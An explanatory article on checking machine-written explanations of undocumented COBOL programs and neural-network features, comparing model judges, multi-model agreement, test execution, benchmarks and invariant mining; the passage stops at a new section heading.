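# Verifying machine-generated explanations of undocumented code and neural networks

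## What an explanation of an undocumented system claims

Large language models now write explanations of undocumented systems. These systems include legacy code, which is old business software still in use although most of its authors and documentation are gone, and trained neural networks, including language models, whose inner workings nobody wrote by hand. An explanation is a description, in words or in a formal language, of what such a system or one of its parts does. The language model that writes it is the explainer. Explainers write fluently about nearly anything, so fluency is weak evidence that an explanation is true, and somebody has to check the explanation against the system.

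### Legacy code and COBOL

Much legacy code is in COBOL, a language from 1959 whose syntax resembles English. Banks, insurers and governments still depend on it. Estimates of how much COBOL remains in use vary widely. *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (Lei, Zou and colleagues, 2025) cites 220 billion lines as of 2020, while *CoSTAR* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 800 billion. Both papers put COBOL's share of financial transactions at 80%.

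A COBOL program has four divisions. The identification division names the program, the environment division describes the machine and its devices, the data division declares every variable, and the procedure division holds the instructions. The instructions are grouped into named blocks called paragraphs, which are roughly like functions in other languages.

Most of these programs lack adequate comments or design documents, and the people who could have supplied them have often retired, according to Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues (2026) in *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization*. Lei and colleagues also found few trustworthy comments in 14 open-source projects. Of the 2,316 functions they reviewed, they kept 243 whose original comment both reviewers accepted as correct.

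An explainer usually gets a program in pieces. Colombo and colleagues chose the paragraph as the unit because they found that single instructions produced long-winded, useless descriptions, while whole programs produced summaries that hid important details. Lei and colleagues also start with paragraphs. One model explains the code of each paragraph, and a second merges those texts into an explanation of a long file and then of the whole project. *AgentModernize* (2026) outputs an inventory of business rules, each with a plain description, its source lines and a confidence grade.

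Working in pieces has a cost. COBOL keeps the size and format of a variable in the data division, away from the instructions that use it, and Lin and colleagues point out that a summary of the instructions alone misses those limits. A small invented routine shows how much can hang on one of them:

```
DATA DIVISION.
WORKING-STORAGE SECTION.
01  BALANCE      PIC 9(6).
01  SHORT-BAL    PIC 9(3).
01  FEE          PIC 9(2).

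PROCEDURE DIVISION.
CHARGE-FEE.
    MOVE BALANCE TO SHORT-BAL
    IF SHORT-BAL < 500
        MOVE 12 TO FEE
    ELSE
        MOVE 0 TO FEE
    END-IF.
```

The PIC clause determines which values a field can hold. In IBM's *Data categories and PICTURE rules*, the pattern 9999 allows 0 through 9999, so the three-digit field here allows 0 through 999. When a program moves a number into a field too short for it, the leading digits are lost. In an example from IBM's language reference, +12345 becomes +45 in a two-digit field. A balance of 1,250 therefore becomes 250, which is below 500, so the customer pays 12. An explainer that has seen only the procedure division would naturally write "accounts below 500 pay 12".

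| Balance | Stored in the short field | Fee one would expect from the explanation | Fee the routine charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 12 | 12 |
| 700 | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,250 | 250 | 0 | 12 |
| 1,700 | 700 | 0 | 0 |

Under the actual rule, an account pays 12 whenever the last three digits of its balance are below 500, which is true of half of all balances from 1,000 upward.

### Neurons, features and circuits

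A neural network computes in layers, each holding a list of numbers called activations. To get the next layer's list, the network multiplies these by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. Each position in a list is called a neuron. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments. Developers design the training process but, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

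Individual neurons are hard to explain because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis, a common account of why this happens, is that a network represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations. A direction meant to stand for one concept is called a feature.

To find features, researchers train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes an activation vector x and computes

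f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)  and  x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. In the standard version, training pushes down the quantity ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The squared term penalises a poor copy of x, and the term with λ penalises activity in f, so that most features stay at zero. SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, with fewer than 1% of them active on a given input, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million on activations from GPT-4.

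A transcoder resembles an SAE but outputs the next layer's activations instead of a copy of its own input. Either can replace part of the original network. The resulting replacement network is easier to read and, ideally, computes nearly the same thing as the original. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that is claimed to produce a given behaviour.

The explainer works from examples for both neurons and features. A program runs a large body of text through the network, records where the feature is most active, and passes those snippets to the explainer with the active words marked. In one set from EleutherAI, a research group, the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the explainer should answer with something like "idioms". *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes one neuron that responds to planning verbs and another that responds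 to loud noises. People could explain a few hundred features by hand, but SAEs can have millions, which is the reason *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives for using language models instead. For a circuit, the explainer can label each feature the same way, but somebody then has to explain how the parts work together. A newer technique, the natural language autoencoder, puts activations into words directly, though *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the technique's inventors list confabulation among its limitations.

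EleutherAI describes a feature that fires, or becomes active, on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". (The example comes from a 2023 paper by Bills and colleagues; Gao and colleagues retell it with "can't" in place of "won't".) An explanation that the feature fires on "stop" would be too broad, because it would include "bus stop", while one that limits it to "stop" after "don't" would be too narrow, because it would leave out "won't".

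### How an explanation can fail

Each of these sentences makes claims about a system, and Sharkey and colleagues would treat them as hypotheses until someone validates them. An explanation is correct if all its claims are true of the system, and complete if it rules out every behaviour the system does not have. It can also match the behaviour but get the mechanism wrong, or be one of several that fit the evidence equally well.

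False and incomplete explanations can be hard to tell apart, because ordinary sentences leave their scope open. For example, "accounts below 500 pay 12" could mean that every account below 500 pays. This is correct, since the routine does charge all of them, but incomplete, because it leaves open what happens at 1,250. The sentence could also mean that only accounts below 500 pay, which is how most people would read it, and this is false. "Fires on 'stop'" has the same ambiguity. It is correct if it means that the feature fires only on "stop", and false if it means that the feature fires on every "stop".

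Let R be the set of inputs on which the system shows the behavior being explained, and E the set that the explanation picks out. "All of E" is true when E lies inside R, and "only E" is true when R lies inside E, so both hold only if the two sets are equal. E is too small for the fee and for the narrow account of "stop", and too large for the broad account. EleutherAI measures these gaps with recall, the share of R that falls within E, and precision, the share of E that falls within R. The broad account of "stop" has high recall and low precision, while the narrow one has low recall and high precision. Anyone who tests an explanation first has to settle whether it means "all", "only" or both, because the verdict can change with the reading.

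Explanations are seldom meant to be complete, though. "The fee is either 0 or 12" is correct but gives almost no information, while an explanation that left nothing open could be as long as the program. Lin and colleagues accept that a concise summary cannot report every constraint, and they train their models to keep the ones that matter when a company moves the program to a new language. Most useful explanations are therefore incomplete on purpose, and the harm depends on what they omit. For example, omitting a field width is harmful if the width changes who pays.

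Suppose the explainer writes that the routine divides the balance by 1,000 and charges 12 if the remainder is below 500. This gives the right fee for every balance, but the routine contains no division. It loses the leading digits because the field holds only three. If a programmer widens the field to four digits, the routine no longer charges the fee on a balance of 1,250, though someone relying on the explanation would still expect it to.

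Neural networks provide less contrived examples. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) that learned modular addition. This is the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12 if the sum exceeded 12. The transformer had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represents numbers as waves, and researchers worked this out only in retrospect. Explaining its method as adding and subtracting would have matched its answers but misdescribed how it reached them.

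Sometimes an explanation describes what activates a part of a system but not what the part does. In one circuit labelled by EleutherAI's explainer, a feature fired on assorted function words and punctuation marks with nothing in common. The feature promotes female pronouns, making "her", "she" and "herself" more likely to come next. The description "fires on function words and punctuation" is true but omits this role, which is why Sharkey and colleagues would prefer descriptions that cover both what activates a part and what its activation causes.

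Sometimes the evidence fits two explanations equally well. If every account on file has a balance under 1,000, then "below 500" and "last three digits below 500" agree on all of them. A million more such accounts would not distinguish the two rules, but a single account with a balance of 1,250 would. Similarly, an explainer that has seen the feature fire only on "don't stop" cannot tell whether it fires after "don't" or after any negation. Such disagreements are common in practice. Kim and colleagues observe that different explainers often contradict each other about the same feature, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two incompatible explanations of the mechanism in a single network, both of which had seemed valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require any valid explanation to yield testable predictions, and would use further criteria, including simplicity, to choose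 between rivals that pass the tests.

### What running the system can settle

People can run both code and networks, so anyone who doubts an explanation can test it. They can enter a balance of 1,250 to check the explanation of the fee, or give the network a sentence about a bus stop and read the feature's activation to check the explanation of "stop". Software testers call the source of right answers in a test an oracle, and here the oracle is usually the running system itself. It gives answers one input at a time, but it can't provide a correct explanation to compare with the new one. Neither field has a collection of correct explanations. Colombo and colleagues have no human-written summaries for comparison, and Kim and colleagues have no ground truth for what a feature means.

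The oracle's answers differ in strength as evidence in the two cases. Each COBOL statement has one definite effect, down to the digit, once the compiler settings are known. For example, IBM documents a statement that moves 123451 into a small binary field and leaves 51 there under one setting and −7621 under another. The fee routine stores its balance as decimal digits, which this setting does not affect. With the settings fixed, one wrong fee refutes a general claim about fees.

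One unexpected activation weakens an explanation of a feature much less than one counterexample weakens an explanation of code. Activations are real numbers, so whether a feature "fires" depends on a chosen threshold, and a short phrase can only approximate a pattern produced by thousands of weights. Even an SAE, which is far more detailed than any phrase, falls well short of the original. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their 16-million-feature SAE, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Checks on explanations of networks therefore tend to yield a degree of fit, while checks on explanations of code can yield a yes or no.

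A programmer chose the name and boundaries of a COBOL paragraph, whereas a neural network feature is identified by a sparse autoencoder, which may do this poorly. Kim and colleagues distinguish failures of the explainer from flaws in the features. An explainer may miss a spelling pattern or a topic that the examples share. But a feature may also be noise, firing on examples with no coherent pattern, or two features may divide one concept, such as mathematical terms, in no sensible way. A better explainer cannot fix a noisy feature, because no short and accurate description of it exists.

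Code also once had a purpose, because somebody decided who should pay 12. Perhaps the intended rule really was that accounts below 500 pay, and the short field did no harm until balances grew past 999. The explanation would then be wrong about what the program does but right about what its author wanted. Running the routine cannot show which rule the author intended. The program's text may not help much either, because years of changes made without the original developers can obscure the intent behind the code, as Lei and colleagues note. A bank that replaces the routine has to decide for itself whether the customer with 1,250 should go on paying. The "stop" feature has no author's intent to recover, because the network's developers chose a training process and never chose that anything should fire after "won't". An explanation of the feature can therefore be right or wrong only about behaviour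 and mechanism.

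## Running tests written from the documentation of code

Researchers usually grade a machine-written summary of code by comparing it with a human-written one. BLEU, the best-known score of this kind, counts the short word sequences that the two texts share. It needs a human-written summary for every piece of code, and legacy code rarely has one. Even when one exists, the score can still be misleading. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano et al., 2025) points out that the developer's comment may be poor, and that a good summary may use entirely different words. A false summary can also score well. "Accounts below 500 pay 12" and "accounts above 500 pay 12" differ by one word, so BLEU rates them as similar.

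### Model judges

A common alternative is to have a second language model grade the summary. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, argues that this method suits summaries particularly well because their quality depends on how people perceive them. Model judges often agree with people. Another review, *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), lists a study in which the correlation between the judges' scores and human scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.84.

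Whether a customer with a balance of 1,250 pays a fee is a question of fact, while readability is subjective. Crupi and colleagues tested how well models judge questions of fact about code. They gave eight models a description and a function, asked whether the function did what the description required, and compared the answers with test results. GPT-4-turbo, the best of the eight, accepted half of the wrong functions as correct. It was better at judging the quality of summaries, where it agreed moderately with human raters. GPT-4-turbo is several generations old, so the rate is out of date, but the trial shows that a model can match people's opinions of a text reasonably well and still miss factual errors.

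### Agreement between models

Colombo and colleagues, at Infosys and the University of Illinois, look for agreement between several models instead of trusting one judge. Three systems summarise the same piece of COBOL: Infosys's own, which uses an OpenAI model, plus Llama 3.3 and Grok 3. A judge model then compares each of the other two summaries with the Infosys one. Each comparison yields a label (agree, mostly agree or disagree) and a score s from 0 to 10. The support u from a comparison equals s if the label is "agree" or "mostly agree", and 0 if it is "disagree". The confidence in the summary is

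Conf = (u₁ + u₂)/2 − penalty, limited to the range 0 to 10.

The penalty applies only if both comparisons end in "disagree". It equals P × (d₁ + d₂)/2, where d = (5 − s)/5 measures how strong a disagreement is and P is a setting, 3.5 in the paper's examples. One "agree" at 10 and one "disagree" at 5 give a confidence of 5, which sends the summary to a human reviewer. Two disagreements, at 3 and 2, give an average support of 0 and a penalty of 1.75, but the confidence stays at 0 because that is its lower limit. The penalty never changes the result with only two comparisons, because any two disagreements already give an average of 0. It could matter only with more models, when some agree and others disagree.

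Colombo and colleagues penalise only cases where both comparisons end in "disagree". They reason that if each comparison wrongly ends in "disagree" with probability α, both do so with probability α². This assumes the errors are independent, which they may not be, because the same judge model makes both comparisons against the same summary.

Even different judges make many of the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on tasks where a judge picks the better of two responses. They convert n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

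n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The errors of the ten open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.206, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In terms of α, suppose two judges each err 10% of the time. They would both be wrong in 1% of cases if their errors were independent, but in about 6% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

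These figures come from preference tasks and may differ for code, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models share more of their errors. Colombo and colleagues recommend mixing model families. Using models from different companies may not be enough, since Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different providers were about as correlated as models from one provider. Adding five small open-weight judges to six frontier ones helped more, raising the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8.

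Colombo and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect an error that all the models share. For the fee routine from the previous section, three models given only the procedure division would probably all write "accounts below 500 pay 12", and the judge would give full marks.

The published test of the ensemble does not show how well agreement works, because it left out the agreement rule. A single model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, summarised code from CardDemo, a sample credit-card application that Amazon publishes. The confidence score combined perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to its own words, with a model's grade for how much of the code the summary covered. The paper describes 100 pieces of code, but its results table covers 30. Experts accepted 16 of the 17 high-confidence summaries, 6 of the 10 in the middle band and none of the 3 at the bottom.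 Acceptance therefore rose with confidence, but with only 17 cases in the top band, the true acceptance rate there could be anywhere from about 71% to nearly 100%.

### Human review and links to the code

Companies that use such summaries add human review. *LLM-Assisted Retro-Documentation for Legacy COBOL Applications in Banking* (Latreche, Marsot and colleagues, 2026) combined a model judge with human reviewers at the bank BNP Paribas. It found that a single model stayed closest to the facts of the code, while several models working together captured its business meaning better.

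*Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I* (Kalohia, 2026) describes a pipeline for a financial company with 3.4 million lines of code. A conventional parser extracts the program's structure, and a model turns it into business rules. Software then checks that every program, paragraph and data item named in a rule exists, and links each rule to the code behind it. Analysts accept or edit the results. The rules agreed with experts' rules 93% of the time. Across the whole portfolio, the tool took roughly 30% of the hours that manual analysis did and made about 8% more errors (5,950 against 5,492).

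The links make review faster, but Kalohia warns that "traceability alone cannot ensure correctness". The false fee rule would have a valid link to the line `IF SHORT-BAL < 500`. To catch the error, a reviewer would also have to look up how many digits `SHORT-BAL` holds.

### Document testing

All of these checks depend on a person or model reading the code correctly. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, proposed running the code instead. They first measured how often comments were wrong by having three models of the time write comments for 180 Java methods, then checking the 540 comments by hand against the code and the developers' own comments. They counted a comment as inaccurate if any statement in it was false. At least half of StarCoder's comments were inaccurate, along with a third of GPT-3's and a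 fifth of GPT-4's.

The researchers then tested whether nine existing methods could predict accuracy, using 141 of GPT-3's comments whose accuracy was clear. Four methods looked for inconsistencies between code and comments, two of them by asking GPT-3. Four others, including BLEU, measured similarity to the human comment or to the code, and the last was designed to detect wrong answers in conversations about software. None had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy. A sample of 141 may be too small to detect a weak relationship, but a weak relationship would not be enough to filter out inaccurate comments.

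GPT-3's errors were of four types:

- **Wrong intent.** One comment said that a method accepts every compression format on a list, while the developer's comment said that it supports only four.
- **Wrong reference.** Another comment referred to a method called addOption, which did not exist in the relevant classes.
- **Missing context.** A comment said that a returned object contains locations in the source code. The object's class, which the model had not seen, has no such fields.
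- **Misread code.** A comment said that a method throws an exception when a parameter is not positive. The code in front of the model returned the value NaN, meaning "not a number".

Running the method can expose errors of the last two types, which were also the more common, but it can't expose wrong intent. Kang and colleagues say their tests can't catch wrong references either, although a check like Kalohia's, which looks up every name in the parsed program, should catch a reference to a method that doesn't exist.

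Document testing works as follows:

1. The software collects the method's signature (its name and arguments), the name of its class, the code that constructs objects of that class, and a few example tests. It leaves out the body of the method, so that the tests depend on the comment and not on the code.
2. A model reads the comment and lists its testable properties in the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]".
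3. The model writes three tests for each property.
4. The software adds the tests to the project's test suite, runs them on the real method and counts passes and failures. It ignores tests that do not compile.

A failing test does not prove that the comment is wrong, because the model may have written a bad test. Kang and colleagues assume only that accurate comments lead to passing tests more often than inaccurate ones do. Let p₁ be the probability that a test passes if the comment is accurate, and p₂ the probability if it is inaccurate, with p₁ greater than p₂. By Bayes' rule, each pass multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by p₁/p₂, and each failure multiplies them by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂). After n_p passes and n_f failures,

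odds(accurate) = prior odds × (p₁/p₂)^n_p × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂))^n_f.

Taking logarithms, dropping the prior (the same for every comment) and dividing by log(p₁/p₂) leaves a simple score:

n_p − w·n_f,  where  w = −log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)) / log(p₁/p₂).

(The paper prints the fraction for w upside down.) If accurate comments passed 80% of their tests and inaccurate ones passed 60%, one failure would cancel about 2.4 passes, so w would be 2.4. In practice the score worked best with w above 10, and Kang and colleagues mostly used 100. At that setting the number of failures determines the ranking, and passes only break ties. They explain that a high w works because a single false statement makes a comment inaccurate, however many passing tests its true statements produce. The formula treats every test as evidence about the whole comment, but each test bears on only one sentence of it.

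Leaving aside comments with wrong intent or references, the score reached an ROC-AUC of 0.67. This is the probability that a randomly chosen accurate comment scores higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one, so guessing would give 0.5. At one cutoff, the filter removed 46% of the inaccurate comments and kept 72% of the accurate ones. If a third of all comments were wrong before filtering, about 27% of the comments it kept would be wrong. This improvement is modest, but none of the nine earlier methods reliably achieved any.

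A developer may gain more from the individual tests than from the score. One comment said that a method returns null when it does not recognise a column. The test written from that sentence failed with an exception, which showed the developer what was wrong. Other failures were misleading. One test needed a file that did not exist. Another was based on a comment that said only that a method was "deprecated", meaning developers should stop using it, but the model added the unsupported claim that calling it would have no effect.

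### The fee rule under test

Kang and colleagues worked only with Java, but the method carries over to the fee routine. A COBOL paragraph has no arguments, so a test has to set BALANCE, run the paragraph and read FEE. Suppose that the model takes "accounts below 500 pay 12" to mean that only those accounts pay. It would then extract two properties and might write these six tests:

| Property | Balance | Expected fee | Actual fee | Result |
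|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the balance is below 500, then the fee is 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | pass |
| | 250 | 12 | 12 | pass |
| | 499 | 12 | 12 | pass |
| When the balance is 500 or more, then the fee is 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 | pass |
| | 750 | 0 | 0 | pass |
| | 1,250 | 0 | 12 | fail |

With w at 100 the score is 5 − 100 = −95, and the explanation fails. Only the test in the last row exposes the error. If the model had tried 999 or 1,700 instead of 1,250, all six tests would have passed. Programmers tend to test near a boundary, and a model that imitates them might choose 500, 501 and 510, which also pass. Random balances between 500 and 999,999 would work better here. Half of them expose the error, so three random tests would miss it only one time in eight.

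The properties the model extracts also determine whether the tests check the "all" or the "only" reading of the sentence. If it extracts just the first property, every test passes, but the result supports a narrower claim than most readers would take from the sentence. The explanation that mentions dividing by 1,000 would also pass every test, because document testing checks only behaviour and has no access to mechanism.

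### CASCADE

*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) looks for conflicts between existing Java methods and the documentation that developers wrote for them. The main weakness of running tests written from documentation is that each bad test can produce a false alarm, so *CASCADE* adds a second phase to filter out bad tests.

In the first phase, a model lists the behaviours that the documentation promises and writes tests for them, much as in Kang's method. If every test passes on the existing code, the tool reports nothing. If any test fails, the second phase begins. A model receives the class with the method's body removed and writes a new body from the documentation. The tool then runs the same tests on this regenerated version, so that each test has one of four outcomes:

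| Existing code | Regenerated code | How CASCADE interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | Code and documentation agree on this point |
| fail | fail | The test is probably wrong, so ignore it |
| fail | pass | The code probably conflicts with its documentation |
| pass | fail | The regenerated code is probably wrong, so report nothing for this method |

CASCADE reports a conflict only if at least one test fails on the existing code and passes on the regenerated code, and none does the reverse. For example, the documentation of the method startsWithAny said that it ignored the difference between upper and lower case, but the code did not. A test that expected "HELLO World!" to start with "hell" failed on the existing code and passed on the regenerated code. If a model had misread the documentation and written a test requiring the text to start with every string on a list, that test would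 have failed on both versions and CASCADE would have ignored it.

To evaluate the tool, the researchers went through 4,474 code changes by hand and found 71 usable cases in which developers had corrected false documentation. They ran the tool on these cases and their 71 corrected versions. The first phase alone found 41 conflicts and raised 27 false alarms, while the full tool found 15 conflicts and raised 2 false alarms. The full tool therefore had a precision of 0.88 (the share of reports that were right) and a recall of 0.21 (the share of conflicts that it found). Asking the same model directly whether code and documentation matched gave a precision of 0.53 to 0.59, depending on the question's wording and how much code the model was given.

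Most documentation is wrong less than half the time, so the researchers also tested the tool on a mixture in which one pair in ten was inconsistent. The tool was no worse at telling consistent pairs from inconsistent ones, but its precision fell to 0.39 because there were now nine times as many consistent pairs. The same 15 correct reports came with about two dozen false alarms. The best of the other methods reached a precision of only 0.20.

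Low recall matters more to someone who wants to trust an explanation than to someone hunting for bugs. In the mixture, 10% of the pairs were inconsistent, as were about 8% of the pairs that CASCADE did not report. A report from CASCADE is worth investigating, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that a pair is consistent.

The researchers also ran versions of CASCADE on real projects in Java, C# and Rust. They reported 13 previously unknown inconsistencies to the maintainers, who have fixed 10. Across the nine projects in their results table, CASCADE found 30 real inconsistencies, 17 of them too minor to report, and raised 44 false alarms. Sometimes the code was at fault, as with a C# method that was documented as returning a random number between any two limits but crashed when the lower limit was very high. A failed test shows that the documentation and the code are inconsistent, but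 somebody still has to decide which one to change. That decision is easier for an explanation of undocumented code, at least at first, because the explanation is supposed to describe whatever the code does.

CASCADE would probably work on the fee routine if the regenerated code compared the full balance with 500, because the test at 1,250 would then fail on the original code and pass on the regenerated code. But the model is also given the surrounding code, which here would include the three-digit field SHORT-BAL. If the model copied the balance into that field, as the original does, the regenerated routine would reproduce the behaviour that the explanation omits. The test would then fail on both versions, and CASCADE would discard it.

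### LegacyCodeBench

*LegacyCodeBench* (Nikita and Thiyagarajan, 2026) applies the idea to COBOL. A model has to document each of 200 programs from public sources. Half of the total score, called behavioural fidelity, depends on running the original program. Software searches the documentation for claims that fit fixed patterns, such as "X is calculated by multiplying Y by Z" or "When X exceeds Y, Z is set to W". It generates inputs for each claim, runs the program and checks the output. Behavioural fidelity is the share of these claims that hold. Another 30% of the total measures how much of the program the documentation covers, and the last 20% measures the documentation's quality.

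The benchmark gives zero for behaviour if it finds no testable claim in the documentation, which stops a model from scoring well by avoiding such claims entirely. However, a single safe claim, such as "FEE must be between 0 and 12", could still earn full marks for behaviour. Such a text would get a low coverage score, but that score is calculated by comparing words, without running anything. The benchmark also gives zero for the whole task if the documentation names an input or output variable that the program does not have.

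Some code cannot run outside a mainframe, including database queries and commands for CICS, IBM's online transaction system. For this code, the benchmark matches the documentation against 16 fixed patterns. A match can show that the documentation mentions a database update, but not that it describes the update's effect correctly. The group of programs that relies on this code is the most complex, with 59 of the 200 programs, so execution provides the least evidence about the programs that are hardest to understand.

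Nikita and Thiyagarajan conclude that models specialised in COBOL "significantly outperform general-purpose models", and name Legacy Insights and AWS Transform. Their own results do not support this:

| Model | Total | Coverage | Documentation quality | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy Insights | 92% | 94% | 96% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 96% | 78% | 91% |
| AWS Transform | 88% | 98% | 68% | 91% |
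| IBM Granite 13B | 87% | 93% | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 92% | 71% | 89% |

Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model, beats AWS Transform overall and ties with it on behaviour. Legacy Insights comes first, but its whole lead over Claude comes from documentation quality. That part of the score depends on having the required sections, valid line citations, a suitable reading level and enough words that explain why. Only the behaviour score involves running the programs, and all five models score between 89% and 91% on it, which is too close to justify ranking specialised models above general ones.

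### Whether regenerating code is circular

Nikita and Thiyagarajan reject the alternative of having a second model write code from the documentation and comparing that code with the original. They call this circular because it tests whether one model understands another, not whether the text describes the program. Two models might share an assumption that the text never states. CASCADE, however, does use regenerated code.

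*Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (Eghbali, Liu and Pradel, 2026) defines good documentation as text from which a model can regenerate equivalent code. The paper's tool, Documentary, writes a description of a Python function, has a model regenerate the function from it, and asks the same model whether the two versions are equivalent. If they aren't, Documentary revises the description and tries again, by default up to five times. The regenerated code passed and failed the same tests as the original for 53.4% of 238 functions, compared with 34.0% when the description was written in one step.

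When the model itself judged the two versions equivalent, tests confirmed this only 66.4% of the time. This supports the objection, since a single model that wrote, read and judged the descriptions approved many that failed when the code was run.

Other models could use the descriptions too, however, so the descriptions must contain more than hints that only the model that wrote them can interpret. GPT-5 nano regenerated equivalent code 89.6% of the time from descriptions that Documentary had approved, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so 74.7% of the time. (The paper gives 88.9% here for GPT-4.1 nano, which had written the descriptions, and does not explain why this differs from the 66.4%.) In another experiment, Eghbali and colleagues gave a model a function's signature and description, without its code, and asked it to fill in the expected values in existing tests. It got 74.2% right with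 Documentary's descriptions, 70.2% with descriptions written in one step and 58.3% with the developers' own.

Some of this success may not come from the description. The model that regenerates a function also sees the rest of the file, and a name such as sort_by_date reveals much of what the function does. A fair test needs a baseline, the share of functions that the model can regenerate from the file without the description.

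Regenerating code from its description tests whether the description is complete as well as correct, so it can reveal omissions that document testing misses. The description "The fee is either 0 or 12" would pass any test written from it, but nobody could rebuild the routine from that sentence.

The objection therefore applies most strongly when a model judges whether the regenerated code is equivalent to the original. It is weaker when tests are used, because the original program then still supplies the right answers. CASCADE uses the regenerated code only to confirm or dismiss an alarm after the existing code has failed a test. The tests and the regenerated code can still share a mistake, as Kiecker and colleagues found in the two false alarms on their balanced data. The documentation had left something unspecified, and the generated tests and the regenerated code both relied on the same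 wrong assumption about it.

LegacyCodeBench also depends on interpretation. It uses fixed patterns to turn sentences into claims, with a model as a fallback when the patterns find fewer than three, and something still has to choose the inputs. Any check that starts from ordinary English needs a reader to turn the sentence into a test, and that reader can be wrong. An explainer can avoid this step by writing its claims in a formal language, for instance as postconditions that a computer can check directly.

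## Mining specifications and measuring how much they say

A formal specification of a routine has two main parts. The precondition states what must hold when the routine starts, and the postcondition states what must hold when it ends. Anyone who writes the fee rule as a postcondition has to choose between "all" and "only", because the notation cannot leave the choice open. In the three versions below, `==>` means "implies", and `BALANCE mod 1000` gives the last three digits of the balance:

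```
True but incomplete
    BALANCE < 500  ==>  FEE = 12

False
    (BALANCE < 500   ==>  FEE = 12)  and
    (BALANCE >= 500  ==>  FEE = 0)

True and complete
    (BALANCE mod 1000 < 500   ==>  FEE = 12)  and
    (BALANCE mod 1000 >= 500  ==>  FEE = 0)
```

A balance of 1,250 is a counterexample to the false version. The complete version allows exactly one fee for each balance. Undocumented code comes with no such statements, so somebody has to derive them from the program, which researchers call specification mining.

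### Properties that held on every run

Daikon, the best-known mining tool, is much older than large language models. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001), in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, describe how it works:

1. Daikon adds instructions to a program that record the values of its variables whenever a procedure starts or ends, and optionally at the top of each loop.
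2. The user runs the program on a set of test inputs.
3. Daikon fills in a fixed list of templates with every variable, pair and triple of variables. The templates include constants (x = a), ranges (a ≤ x ≤ b), orderings (x < y), linear relations (y = ax + b) and remainders (x mod b = a). Daikon also adds useful quantities that are not variables in the program, such as the sum of a list.
4. It checks each candidate property against the recorded values, one set at a time, and drops the property at the first violation.

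Some properties survive by luck, so Daikon estimates how likely that is. Suppose x can take r equally likely values, one of them zero, and x was never zero in s recordings. The probability of this happening by chance is

(1 − 1/r)^s.

If x is equally likely to take any of 200 values, including zero, the chance that zero never appears is about 61% after 100 recordings and 0.7% after 1,000. At the 1% limit used in the 2001 paper, Daikon would report "x is never zero" only in the second case.

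In one test, Ernst and colleagues ran Daikon on a textbook program that adds up a list, using 100 random lists of 7 to 13 numbers. Daikon found the textbook's postcondition, that the result equals the sum of the list, and a precondition missing from the textbook, that the variable N equals the length of the list. But it also reported that N lies between 7 and 13, which is true only of the test inputs.

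This is why Daikon's output is only "likely" to be true. The chance test guards against too few runs, but it can't help when all the runs are alike. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a stack, a data structure that holds a pile of items. Daikon reported that the items were never null (empty references), but only because no test had put a null on the stack.

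The fee routine shows both the weakness and the strength of the method. If every recorded balance were under 1,000, Daikon would report that SHORT-BAL equals BALANCE. One balance of 1,250 would eliminate that property. Given enough varied balances, Daikon could then find a better one, because its templates also cover the difference between two variables: BALANCE − SHORT-BAL is always a multiple of 1,000. Combined with the range of SHORT-BAL, 0 to 999, this describes exactly what the short field does to a balance. (Daikon has no COBOL version, but it accepts tables of recorded values from any source.)

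A second tool can check whether a likely property is always true. In *Static verification of dynamically detected program invariants*, Nimmer and Ernst (2001) passed the properties Daikon proposed to ESC/Java, which analyses a program's text without running it. The 2007 paper reports that in such experiments the checker could prove more than 95% of the properties Daikon proposed, and that Daikon found more than 90% of the properties needed for a proof.

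### Models that propose and verifiers that check

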